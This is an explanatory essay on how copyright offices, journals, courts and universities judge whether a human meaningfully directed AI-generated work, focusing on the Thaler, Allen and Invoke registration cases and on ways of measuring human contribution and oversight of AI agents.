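# How institutions decide whether a human meaningfully directed AI-generated work

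## What is being decided, and what a measure of oversight would need

Most work that people make with generative AI, whether text, images, music or computer code, is partly human and partly machine. Several kinds of institution now have to decide whether the human part was large enough, or of the right kind, for the work to count as that person's. Copyright offices face this question when someone applies to register an image, journals when someone submits a manuscript, courts when a lawyer files a brief, and universities when a student hands in an essay. They have no common standard, and they accept different kinds of proof.

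*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how much human effort AI-assisted work takes, shows how mixed human and AI contributions can be. According to its contribution statement, Anthropic's AI model Claude contributed to the mathematical model, simulation code, literature search, drafting and revision, and figures. The human author, J.L., supplied the original observation and core hypothesis, directed the research, evaluated the claims, approved the manuscript and took responsibility for its errors. A journal might care most about who takes responsibility for errors. A copyright office would want to know who determined the wording, and a university examiner might want to watch J.L. derive the model on a whiteboard.

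### How a prompt becomes an output

A prompt is an instruction, usually in words, that a person gives to a generative AI system. A language model processes the prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the text is complete. The probability of a whole output is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it (Xie, Qi et al., 2024, *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*). A prompt makes some texts more likely and others less likely. Many different texts are likely after a request for a poem about the sea, but very few are likely after a prompt that contains a finished draft and asks for its grammar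 to be corrected.

Many image generators start instead from random visual noise and turn it into a picture that fits the prompt. A number called the seed fixes the noise. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) notes that users of Midjourney, a popular image generator, get nearly identical images if they repeat both the prompt and the seed. With a new seed, the same prompt gives a different picture. The seed can also affect how well the picture fits the prompt. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) found that some seeds give significantly more accurate results when a prompt specifies the number and position of objects. Text also varies between runs, and sampling is not the only cause. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly changes the sum. *LLM-42*, by Gond, Kamath and colleagues, traces some of the variation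 to this rounding, because the order changes with the number of requests the hardware is processing together.

In a test, the Copyright Office asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a pipe-smoking cat with glasses and a robe, busy with a Sunday paper. Its prompt also specified fog, lighting, framing and highly detailed wood. The image included the cat, the glasses and the pipe but not the detailed wood. Gemini filled in the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression, which the prompt had not specified, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different image.

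Some of what a prompt leaves open is settled by the model's tendencies rather than by chance. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 language models to the same open-ended requests, then picked out the 50 most similar answers to each request. On average those 50 came from about eight different models, and some phrases recurred word for word across models. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute the strength of this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They looked at pairs of answers to one prompt that expressed different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of them passed the similarity threshold that the earlier paper had used. The earlier paper's own pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some real sameness may remain, and Schaeffer and colleagues do not settle the matter. The dispute matters little for a decision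 about human contribution, because the person did not determine the cat's pose whether it came from the model's tendencies or from the random draw. A user may contribute little even to a predictable output, which is why the Copyright Office treats the degree of human control, rather than predictability, as the issue.

### Prompting, editing and delegating

The human contribution varies greatly with how people use these systems. With a single prompt, the person describes what they want and accepts the result. With repeated prompting, they look at the result, revise the wording and run it again, sometimes hundreds of times. Commenters to the Copyright Office disagreed about what this repetition adds. A publishers' association compared it to an artist dabbing paint on a canvas until the image matches the one in mind. The Authors Guild compared it to spinning a roulette wheel, and the Office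 took much the same view, describing each new attempt as another roll of the dice. That seems a little unfair to a user who learns from each result, since a better prompt makes the desired image more likely. Still, unless the user fixes the seed, each run redraws the entire picture, including the parts the user liked.

Editing part of an output lets a person decide where an element goes and what stays as it was. In Midjourney's tutorial, the user starts with the prompt "meadow trail lithograph", selects one of the resulting images, marks a region of it by hand and changes "trail" to "stream". The system then regenerates only the marked region. A person can also start from their own drawing, and if its lines survive in the output, anyone can see what they contributed.

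The fourth way is to hand a whole task to an agent, an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by browsing the web or running code. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It compares different roles using the same request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An operator plans the research, finds the datasets and calls on the agent for summaries or bits of code. A collaborator rewrites the agent's plan, keeps some of the work (here, the hypotheses and the data analysis) and can take over at any point. A consultant comments on the plan and the findings but cannot freely edit them. Approvers and observers are even less involved. Because the opening request is the same in each case, the prompt alone does not show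 whether the user did most of the research or hardly any.

### What each institution has at stake

For copyright offices, the stake is ownership. Registration helps a person enforce exclusive rights over a work, and an office that registers too freely gives people rights over things nobody created. Shira Perlmutter, then Register of Copyrights, argued in the announcement *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) that protecting expression determined by a machine would undermine the constitutional goals of copyright.

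A journal must credit the right people, and it needs someone who will answer for the paper if a result is wrong. Courts need reliable filings, because a judge who trusts an invented precedent may decide a case wrongly. Universities need proof that students have learned. Xie and colleagues describe administrators torn between banning AI and embracing it. They also describe instructors who worry that students will submit work of varying originality, making assessment unfair.

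Because these stakes differ, the same behaviour can be enough for one institution but not for another. Suppose someone has an AI system draft a long document, then checks every reference and corrects the mistakes. A lawyer who does this may have given the court what it needs, but a student who does it with an essay has shown some skill at checking and perhaps very little of what the course was meant to teach.

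### Tests, evidence, products and processes

A test is what must be true of a person's part in the work for the institution to accept it as theirs. Evidence is what the institution examines to find out whether the test is met. For example, a test might be that the student can explain the argument unaided. An oral examination, an edit history or the student's word could each serve as evidence of that, but some are much more reliable than others. A sensible test can fail in practice because nobody has decent evidence of whether it is met.

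The easiest evidence to provide is disclosure, a statement that someone used AI and sometimes how. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) contains one of the more careful examples. A contributor named Mohseni lists their own arguments separately from Claude's help with literature and drafting, and credits a review by ChatGPT with prompting one suggestion. Mohseni also discloses that Claude drafted the statement from the session record before Mohseni reviewed and edited it. The disclosure is admirably frank, but a reader without the session record has to take Mohseni's word for it.

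Institutions can also judge either the product, which is the finished work, or the process that created it. Judging the process calls for process evidence, such as prompts, drafts, edit histories or screen recordings.

Xie and colleagues score the human share of a text by measuring how much the prompt raises the probability that a language model assigns to the output. They calculate the negative logarithm of that probability without the prompt, I(y), and with it, I(y|x). The score is 1 − I(y|x)/I(y), so if the value falls from 100 to 40 when the prompt is included, the human share is 60%. A second version of the score doesn't use the prompt and estimates the least that a person must have contributed to the text.

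*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) uses interaction logs instead. It splits the final text into short runs of words, looks for each run in the AI's earlier suggestions, and attributes a match to the AI unless the user had already typed those words in the corresponding prompt. The result is the share of the text that came from AI suggestions. This is closer to what happened, but it still counts ideas that the user took from the AI and reworded as the user's, along with anything pasted in from a different AI system outside the log.

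Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, explain why a prompt and a final text can never establish who contributed what. They imagine two cases. In the first, a person works out the claims and asks a model to polish them. In the second, an earlier AI session produces both the claims and the prompt, and the person pastes the prompt in. The prompt and final text are identical in both cases. If the true human contribution is c in the first case and zero in the second, any method that uses only the prompt and final text must give both the same figure, which will be wrong by at least c/2 in one of them. A better model does not help, because the missing fact is not in the record. Amin and colleagues conclude that claims about contribution need process evidence, such as authenticated logs or revision histories, though even these do not establish the intellectual value of what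 a person did.

### Five questions for every case

Rules written for images, research papers, court briefs and essays are hard to compare directly. Five questions put them on the same footing:

1. Which human act counts?
2. What evidence shows it?
3. Who must prove it?
4. When does anyone check?
5. What follows from failure?

The last three can matter as much as the test. A demanding test has little effect if the institution takes the applicant's word and checks only if there is a dispute, while having applicants sign under threat of a penalty can make even a mild test change behaviour substantially.

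### From authorship to oversight

Human oversight is a person's real ability to understand, monitor, correct or stop what an AI system does. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when necessary, and they judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a common classification in which the human is in the loop (approving each decision), on the loop (watching and stepping in on exceptions) or over the loop (setting objectives and reviewing overall performance). A person can hold any of these positions without doing much. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change what happens, adequate knowledge of the situation,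 self-control, and the intention to do the job properly.

Authorship usually concerns a finished work, while oversight usually concerns a system that is still running. In both, someone has to decide whether a person exercised judgement on the AI's output or rubber-stamped it, approving it without exercising judgement. A test built for authorship might therefore help to measure oversight. An operational measure, one that people could apply routinely to real cases, would have to meet five requirements.

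A measure of oversight has to rest on something an assessor can observe. An assessor can easily check whether a stop button works, but not whether the overseer wants to do the job properly. Records can also be incomplete. When Anthropic studied how customers use its models as agents, it could not see any human review that took place later in the customers' own systems.

The measure also has to track real influence or judgement, and obvious counts can mislead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. A count of approvals would suggest that oversight declines with experience. But interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to around 9%, which Anthropic interprets as experienced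 users watching for trouble instead of approving each step. Interruptions are an imperfect measure too, since 17% of them happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A lack of intervention is the hardest to interpret, because an overseer who never intervenes may be attentive to a system that works well or may not be looking at all.

Two assessors who look at the same case should reach the same answer. Xie and colleagues offer indirect evidence on this by comparing their score with human judgments. Judges saw 1,500 pairs of cases and chose the case in each pair with more human contribution, and they agreed with the score on about 96% of pairs. But the researchers used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and most of the disagreements were on pairs that differed by less than 0.2. Judges can easily agree when one person polished their own draft and another typed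 a title, but institutions mostly need help with the cases in between.

A measure must also be hard to fake, especially when money, a degree or legal liability depends on the result. Amin and colleagues showed that a user can raise the Xie score a lot without contributing anything of substance. In one experiment, the same set of articles scored an average of 85% human or 15% human, depending on which version of the prompt the evaluator had.

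Finally, the measure has to be practical for large volumes of work. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex. It thinks one likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Measuring oversight also gets harder as the number of actions grows. Anthropic used Claude to classify its sample of nearly a million actions, and privacy rules kept its researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand.

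## The US Copyright Office and an image made with 624 prompts

American copyright law protects the work of authors, and the Copyright Office will not register something that it thinks has no human author. The simplest AI case is one in which the applicant says no human created the work. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He listed his AI program, the Creativity Machine, as the picture's sole author and himself as the picture's owner, and wrote on the form that the machine had created it autonomously. The Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the refusal in Thaler v. Perlmutter.

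The court relied on the text of the Copyright Act. A copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some rights pass to the author's widow, widower or children, and an application must give the author's nationality or domicile. These provisions make little sense if a machine can be an author. In March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, so the rule that an author must be human looks secure.

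Thaler argued in court that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but the judges did not consider this argument because he had waived it before the Office. They also did not decide how much AI a human author may use. *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* (2025), a law-firm article, predicts that this question will come up in Allen v. Perlmutter, a case before the federal district court in Colorado. Jason Allen won the fine art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair with an image he made using Midjourney. Unlike Thaler, he named himself as the sole author when he applied to register the image.

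### How Allen made the image

Allen applied to register the image, "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", on 21 September 2022. His application did not mention AI. The Office knew he had used Midjourney only because the prize had made national news. The examiner asked him how he had used it and what his prompts were. Much of his answer appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* (2023), the Review Board's final refusal letter.

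Allen had entered revisions and prompts at least 624 times. His prompt began with a description of the overall subject and a second description, so that the software would combine two ideas. He then specified the genre, the tone (using professional art terms), how lifelike the image should look, how to use colour, the composition, and the style or era. He finished with a writing technique of his own, meant to make the image "pop", and some of Midjourney's optional settings, which control things such as the picture's proportions. Each run gave him a grid of four candidate images. Near the end he chose one, used the variations feature to generate four more with a similar style and composition, and accepted one of those.

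He then edited the image in Photoshop. He removed a crack in the floor near the central figures' feet, a deformed tower, a dark scar in the city and a blemish in the sky, and filled the gaps with content-aware tools. He also did some brushwork, blurring and sharpening. Finally, he enlarged the picture with Gigapixel AI, which he said adds nothing original.

Jason Allen never gave the Office the text of any of his prompts. He called them confidential and compared disclosing them to explaining a magic trick, which seems far less impressive once people know how it works. The Office therefore had only his description of the kinds of things he had typed. He was more specific when he sued in September 2024. According to *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler*, he told the court that he had prompted for women in Victorian dresses performing opera on a stage, with space helmets, an audience and a window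 onto the world outside. This detail may have come too late to help him, because a court reviewing an agency's decision considers only the record the agency had.

### What counts as control

Copyright protects a work's expression, meaning its particular words, shapes or sounds, but anyone may use its ideas. In 1989 the Supreme Court described the author as, generally, the person who translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression. The Copyright Office applies this to AI through a control test of whether the human determined the output's expressive details, not only the idea behind it. Its 2023 guidance gives the example of someone asking an AI system for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The result will probably be recognisable as a poem, mention copyright and sound like Shakespeare, but the system determines the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure.

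A person can pass this test without physically making anything. The U.S. Copyright Office's court filing against Allen, *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), cites a 1991 case about a man who assembled a set of maps and had a printing firm combine them. He could be the author of the combined map because he had directed the work in specific detail and the printer only had to transcribe it. In two other cases, the person giving instructions was not an author. One had described her company's needs to a team of programmers. The other, a home builder, had given a draughtsman a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings.

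These cases differ in how much the instructions left undecided, which was almost nothing for the printer and nearly everything for the programmers. By the same reasoning, someone who asks a language model to fix the spelling in a finished essay is in much the same position as the man with the maps. Someone who asks for a poem about the sea is closer to the home builder, though probably without the equivalent of a sketch.

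### From application to refusal

The Review Board first considered whether Allen's picture contained more than a trivial (*de minimis*) amount of AI-generated material. It clearly did, because the subjects, poses, composition and lighting of the Midjourney image are nearly identical in the finished work. The Board acknowledged that later cases might be harder to decide.

The Board then had to decide who had determined the details of that material. If Allen had, he could have claimed the image regardless of the software he used. It found that his only contribution to the Midjourney image was the text of the prompt, and that the image's appearance depended on how Midjourney processed that text.

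Allen could still have registered the work with a disclaimer, a statement that excludes the AI-generated material from what the applicant claims. It can be as short as a description of the content followed by the words "generated by artificial intelligence". The applicant does not have to list the tools or estimate how much of the work they generated. The requirement to disclaim material is much older than generative AI. A publisher who registers a new edition of a public-domain novel must exclude the novel and claim only what is new, such as an introduction and illustrations.

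In October 2022, the examiner asked Allen to exclude what Midjourney had generated, and he declined. He objected that creators would have to list every tool and its share of the work, but the Office says it does not require this. The Office refused registration that December. It reconsidered twice at his request and refused again in June and September 2023.

The examiner did credit Allen with new creative authorship in the finished picture, and the June 2023 decision accepted that his Photoshop edits were original enough to register. The Review Board was more cautious in September. It said it would need more information about the edits, because content-aware fill requires little or no input from the user and routine repairs, such as sharpening or balancing colours, do not qualify for copyright. Government lawyers now think Allen could probably have registered the work if he had accepted a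 disclaimer. He presumably refused because the registration would have covered only his changes to the picture, not the figures, their poses or the lighting.

### Why repeated prompting did not help

In its January 2025 report on copyrightability, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give the user sufficient control over the output, at least with the technology then generally available. It used the image of the bespectacled cat as an example, since the prompt had left the cat's breed and pose open. The Office accepts that writing a prompt can be creative, and has said that some prompts may deserve copyright as pieces of writing, which would make the user the author of the prompt but not of the picture.

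The Copyright Office rejected the argument that writing many prompts makes a user the author, which is Allen's obvious defense. According to the *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report* by the Copyright Alliance, a copyright advocacy group, the Office likened this argument to "sweat of the brow", the theory that hard work earns copyright, which the Supreme Court rejected in Feist v. Rural in 1991. Six hundred attempts take far longer than one, but if each is another roll of the dice, the last gives the user no more control over the picture than the first. The Office also rejected "authorship by adoption", the idea that a user can become the author of an output by choosing it and accepting it as their own.

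In Allen's case the Office also relied on Midjourney's documentation. The company advises users to concentrate on the main concepts and says that very long prompts are not always better. It also warns that its system does not understand grammar or sentence structure as people do. A user who asks for a party with "no cake" will probably get a cake. Anything the user leaves out "will be randomized".

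The U.S. Copyright Office supported this in its brief with images other people had generated. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" had produced twelve green owl-shaped pitchers, all with different shapes, shades and eyes. Another user had asked for a happy white bunny with low ears, but several of the bunnies had high ears, one was missing an ear, and at least one looked unhappy.

This is good evidence about Midjourney, but it shows little about what Allen might have achieved after 600 attempts, because most of the examples are short prompts and the manual is for general users. Allen has little reason to complain, since he withheld the prompts that might have shown something different. But the government's lawyers also argue that his prompts would not have helped him however detailed they were, because a written description of a complex image always omits important elements, which Midjourney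 would randomise. If that is right, the Office's promise to decide each case on its facts means very little for people who only type prompts into a system like Midjourney, because their claims would fail whatever they typed.

In *The US Copyright Office is Anti-Prompt*, Gans objects that users can sometimes get the same output twice. This is correct, since Midjourney allows it with a fixed seed, but a user who reproduces the Office's image of a cat still has not chosen the cat's breed.

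### Photography, accidents and the commissioned artist

Allen asked the court on 25 August 2025 to decide the case in his favour without a trial. Edward Lee, a law professor, filed a supporting brief on 3 September, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*. The Supreme Court held in Feist that copyright requires only an "extremely low" level of creativity, and Allen first argues that a picture that won a state art competition easily reaches it. The Office objects that most of the creativity is not Allen's, though it does not dispute that the picture is creative.

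Allen's best precedent is Burrow-Giles v. Sarony, an 1884 case about a portrait of Oscar Wilde by the photographer Napoleon Sarony. Photography was still fairly new, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether someone who used a camera could be an author. It held that copyright could cover photographs so far as they represent the author's "original intellectual conceptions". Sarony had posed Wilde, selected and arranged the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and evoked the expression he wanted. Allen argues that the Court asked whether a person had made creative choices about what a machine produced, and that he had made many himself, about genre, tone, colour, composition and style.

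The Office reads the same passage as a list of things Sarony physically settled before he took the picture. The viewer sees the pose he arranged and the draperies he chose. Allen told the Office that he had specified a style and era, but a style such as Renaissance art is an idea that many different pictures could express. On the record it had, the Office's reading seems the better one. The account Allen later gave the court brings him somewhat closer to Sarony, because asking for Victorian dresses and space helmets is at least a choice of costume, though Midjourney still determined what each dress looked like.

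Allen also argues that the Office holds him to a standard that photographers have never had to meet. Courts have not refused copyright to a photographer for lacking "sufficient control" over the result, and they have long protected works that are partly the product of chance. He cites Bell v. Catalda, a 1951 decision about engravings, in which the judges remarked that an engraver whose hand slipped at a clap of thunder could adopt the accidental variation and copyright it.

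The Office replies that the engraver's slip is still the engraver's own work, and that adopting it is different from adopting something made by someone else. The Office does not treat randomness as a bar to copyright. In the 2025 report it accepted that a painter like Jackson Pollock is an author, because the painter is principally responsible for carrying out the idea. Randomness matters in Allen's case because it shows how much of the picture he did not determine. Photographers also do not own everything in the frame. In Harney v. Sony, a court found that the copyright in a photograph of a father carrying his daughter did not cover their pose, their clothes, or the church and bright blue sky behind them.

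Harney helps the Office less than it may seem to, because Allen could point out that nobody expects a photographer to disclaim the sky. The Office can answer that its disclaimer rule exempts obvious material. Viewers know that a landscape photographer did not make the clouds, but they can't tell by looking at Allen's picture which parts came from Midjourney. That is a reason to treat the two differently, although it has more to do with keeping the public register accurate than with how much control the person had.

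The Office thinks the closest comparison is an art collector who commissions a painting, gives the artist general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one. The collector is not the painter, however exacting the directions. I think the comparison is right about what the collector contributes, but not about who gets the copyright. A commissioned artist has a copyright and can sell it to the collector, whereas nobody has one in the image that Midjourney generated. Allen complained to the Office about this "void of ownership", and the Review Board answered that the Constitution and the Copyright Act define which works get protection. Allen's complaint is an argument for a new kind of right. Congress could create one, but the Office advised against it in its 2025 report.

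Allen and Lee both accuse the Office of inventing its test. Under its 2023 guidance, the Office asks whether a human or a machine conceived and executed the "traditional elements of authorship", a phrase that comes from a remark about computers in the Register's annual report for 1965. The Office says the phrase only restates what courts have required since Sarony. Lee notes that no federal court has yet reviewed the test for an image made with prompts, and argues that the refusal conflicts with the statute and precedent and that copyright has always accommodated new technologies and new ways to create. History partly supports Lee. The Supreme Court did allow copyright in a photograph, but it based its decision on what Sarony had done for one portrait and left open whether an ordinary snapshot would qualify.

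### How far a ruling could reach

The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026. As of June, the latest entry on the *Allen v. Perlmutter* page of Law360, a legal news service, was the government's January filing. When a ruling comes, it may be narrow. Judges defer to an agency's findings of fact, although they now interpret statutes for themselves. Allen argues only that at least some of the picture reflects his creative decisions. The court could accept that and still rule for the Office, because he had to disclaim the rest. If Allen wins, the court would probably send the application back to the Office to reconsider, since the government argues that a judge in this kind of case cannot order a registration.

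The technology Allen used also limits the case. In a footnote, the U.S. Copyright Office sets aside newer models, released in early 2025, that let a user edit an image step by step in plain English. Nothing in the record suggests that Allen's first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the 624th. The government's lawyers add that at each stage he could only accept the entire image or reject it and try again.

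That is slightly too strong even for Allen. The variations feature, which the same brief describes, started from an image he chose and kept its overall style and composition. But it did not let him specify what to keep and what to change, whereas a model that edits on instruction does. Suppose a user asks for three singers on a stage, then moves one of them to the back, turns her dress green and dims the lights, keeping everything else each time. After fifty such edits, much of the picture follows from the user's requests, and the early decisions have survived the later ones. The model still draws the folds of the dress, but Sarony did not make the draperies in his photograph either.

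According to the Copyright Alliance, the Office said in 2025 that a different conclusion might be right if prompts came to control the output so closely that the system no longer filled in the gaps. Any image generator will probably fill in some gaps, but the Office has given no figure or rule of thumb for how many are too many.

The result of the control test therefore depends on the tool as well as the person. Someone with the same picture in mind and the same patience as Allen could fail with the Midjourney of 2022 and perhaps pass with a newer model. This is reasonable for a test of control, since the person using the newer model has more control. But findings about any one system also go out of date quickly. The editing models had already been available for most of a year when the government filed its brief.

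### The final product and the process behind it

The government's lawyers also argue in their brief that Allen's 624 rounds of prompting are irrelevant. They quote Meshwerks v. Toyota, a 2008 case about digital models of cars, in which Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals court judge, wrote that in assessing originality "we look only at the final product, not the process". That rule is hard to reconcile with how the Office handled the application.

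Yet the Office's examiner asked Allen how he made the image, requesting the prompts, the original Midjourney output and a description of the later edits. The Review Board began its analysis with how the work was created, and under the 2023 guidance the outcome depends on how the AI tool operates and how the applicant used it.

The two can be reconciled, because Meshwerks is about whether a finished work is original enough, which does not depend on hours of labour, while the Office was asking who the originality came from. Nobody can tell that from the picture, just as Amin and colleagues showed that nobody can tell it from a finished text. An office that looked only at the final product therefore could not apply the control test.

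But the brief conflates these questions. It dismisses the 624 prompts as mere effort, then counts them against Allen because a person who determined what the image looked like would not have had to keep trying until an acceptable one turned up. That seems unfair, because novelists and painters also make many attempts, and nobody concludes from their discarded drafts that they had no control over the last one.

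How the prompts and images changed between attempts would be more informative than the number of attempts. It would be some evidence of control if Allen repeatedly changed a phrase about the light and the light changed as he wanted. If the light changed at random whatever he typed, the Office's comparison to dice would be fair. Checking this would require both the prompts and the images, in order. The Office asked for the prompts, but Allen refused to provide them.

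### Half a million applications a year

Very few applications get this much attention. The Office examines about half a million a year and relies on what applicants say in the form and any correspondence. By January 2025, it had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material. Schliep (2026), in *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works*, reported more than 6,000 such registrations on 21 April 2026. Three weeks later, Perlmutter (2026), in *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter*, told a Senate subcommittee that the total had passed 7,000.

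Those are running totals, and they cover only works whose applicants disclaimed the AI-generated part. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Facts at a Glance* lists 415,780 registrations of all kinds for the 2025 fiscal year alone, including 79,712 in the visual arts, so all the AI registrations to date amount to less than 2% of one year's total. The share of newly registered works that contain some AI-generated material may well be higher, but nobody can tell from these figures, because they omit works whose applicants didn't disclose it.

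Allen did not mention AI on his form, and he would very likely have received a certificate if his picture had not won at the state fair. The Office registered the comic book Zarya of the Dawn before it discovered that the images came from Midjourney. Applicants who don't disclose such material take a risk. A certificate creates a legal presumption that the copyright is valid, but a court can throw the registration out if the owner knowingly claimed someone else's material, as a federal court in New Mexico did in 2023. That happens only if there is a lawsuit and the other side asks how the owner made the work. For most registered works, nobody ever asks, and the applicant's own description is the only evidence of human control that anyone sees.

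## An image registered on the strength of about 35 edits

Kent Keirsey, the founder and chief executive of the AI image company Invoke, made "A Single Piece of American Cheese" with the company's software and recorded the process on video. The video gave the Copyright Office evidence of how much he did, whereas for most works it has only the applicant's word. Every part of the picture came from an AI model, and the editing reportedly took ten minutes. The Office registered the picture in January 2025, but only for the way Keirsey had chosen and combined the parts.

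### How Keirsey made the image

Like Allen, Keirsey started with a prompt. It described fractured glass, faces in the facets, glazed brushstrokes and "spaghetti noodle hair", according to the Patry Copyright Blog's *Cheese and AI*, which quotes a white paper by Invoke. A second prompt listed things to avoid, such as blur. The model generated three images, and Keirsey put one on a digital canvas and enlarged it.

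The rest was inpainting, the same kind of region editing as in Midjourney's meadow tutorial. The user marks a region, writes a prompt for it and picks one of the results, or tries again if none is good. The software leaves the other parts of the image unchanged. Settings control, among other things, how much the new content can differ from the old.

Keirsey did this more than 35 times, or about once every 17 seconds. Some edits refined existing details, while others added a third eye, an upper body, internal organs and a slice of melting cheese on top of the head.

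### Copyright in an arrangement

Invoke's claim relied on an old rule that a person can own an arrangement of things they do not own. The editor of a poetry anthology can hold copyright in the choice and order of the poems without having any rights in the poems themselves. The arrangement must still be creative. In Feist, the Supreme Court refused to protect a telephone directory that listed everyone in alphabetical order. The U.S. Copyright Office cites Feist when it assesses designs built from common shapes, because the Court recognised that some ways of arranging unprotected material qualify for copyright and others do not.

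Applied to AI, this becomes the selection-and-arrangement test, under which the human must have creatively chosen, combined or modified AI-generated parts. Mondaq's *Copyrightability of AI Outputs* notes that the Office does not consider picking one output from several a creative act in itself. Keirsey's choice of one starting image out of three would therefore not have qualified the image for copyright on its own.

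The Office had already applied the test to Zarya of the Dawn, a comic by Kristina Kashtanova, in February 2023. Kashtanova wrote the text and generated the pictures with Midjourney, using "hundreds or thousands" of prompts. When the Office learned this, it cancelled the original certificate and issued a narrower one. Knowing Machines' *Registration of “Zarya of the Dawn”* describes the new certificate as covering the text and the selection, coordination and arrangement of the text and AI-generated artwork. The certificate does not cover the individual pictures.

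The Volokh Conspiracy's blog post *Copyright Office* reproduces much of the decision letter, including the Office's reasons. The Office thought Midjourney prompts were closer to suggestions than orders. It added that someone who found pictures by typing the same words into an image search engine would not be their author, however well the pictures matched what the person had in mind.

The arrangement of a comic is easy to see because the pictures are separate and somebody has to decide where each one goes. *US Copyright Office on AI* (Lord, 2025) reports that South Korea has registered an AI-generated film on similar grounds. Invoke had to persuade the US Copyright Office that a person could also arrange AI-generated material within a single picture.

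### From refusal to registration

The Office at first refused the application, in August 2024, because the picture lacked "the human authorship necessary to support a copyright claim". Invoke, represented by the law firm Cooley, responded with a time-lapse video of the editing and an explanation of what Keirsey had done. It compared the picture to a collage, in which an artist makes something original out of other people's material.

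The Office registered the picture on 30 January 2025. It found enough human authorship in "the selection, arrangement, and coordination of the AI-generated material", according to its letter, which PetaPixel's *This is the First-Ever AI Image to Be Granted Copyright Protection* quotes. Invoke is the legal author because Keirsey made the picture as its employee.

PetaPixel attributes the change of mind to the video, but the Office's policy was also developing. *Has the Copyright Office become more receptive to AI-generated works?* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) points out that the Office's 2023 guidance mentioned selection and arrangement but included almost nothing about how someone could do either with AI. In its 2025 report, published the day before the registration, the Office discussed region editing in some detail and concluded that such tools, unlike prompts alone, can let a user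 "control the selection and placement of individual creative elements". Whether the result is original enough still depends on the case.

### What other people can copy

The registration covers the "selection, coordination, and arrangement of material generated by artificial intelligence", as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *Navigating the Intersection of AI and Copyright*. The law firm considers it inaccurate to call this the first AI-generated image to receive copyright registration, because the Office did not protect the picture as a whole and was following the approach it had taken with Zarya.

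Invoke (2025) confirms that it claimed no rights in the individual inpainted segments, so anyone can cut out the third eye or the slice of cheese and use it in another picture. A commenter on ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI-generated image received copyright registration based on “selection, coordination, and arrangement”* found it absurd that the Office treats putting the cheese on the head as human artistry but doesn't protect the cheese itself, although it would have protected a slice that Keirsey had painted or photographed.

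Copying the entire picture also copies the arrangement, so it would presumably infringe. It is less clear whether someone would infringe by generating a new glass face and adding a new eye and a new slice of cheese in the same places. Invoke could argue that it owns exactly that placement. The other side could answer that a face with cheese on its head is only an idea, and that the model had determined much of the layout before Keirsey edited anything. The certificate does not mark which parts of the layout are his. In *Copyrightability and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Authors Alliance expects that courts will need some framework for separating human from AI expression in what looks like a single work, and doubts that their existing methods will be adequate.

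### Why ten minutes succeeded where 624 prompts failed

Neither decision depended on effort. Kashtanova reported that some images took over a year from conception to creation, and the Office still gave no protection to the individual pictures. The difference is in what each person's input determined. Allen's prompts applied to the whole image, so each new run could change everything, while Keirsey's edits changed only the area he had marked. Keirsey decided to put cheese on the head, although the model determined how it melted.

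The two claims also differed in scope. Allen claimed the whole image and refused to disclaim the AI-generated parts, while Invoke disclaimed everything the model had drawn. If Invoke had claimed as much as Allen did, it would almost certainly have lost. Invoke also showed the Office its entire process, whereas Allen withheld his prompts. Because of these differences, the two cases can't show how much the choice between prompting and inpainting affected the outcomes, although the 2025 report leaves little doubt that the Office thinks the distinction matters.

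ChatGPT Is Eating the World calls that distinction false because inpainting also involves prompts. The blog proposes testing whether the person made a minimally creative selection or arrangement by any means. It accepts that inpainting gives more direct control, but newer models that edit on instruction narrow the gap. A user who types "put a slice of melting cheese on top of the head" makes the same decision as Keirsey without marking a region, and it would be odd for copyright to depend on whether someone specified the location with a mouse or a sentence.

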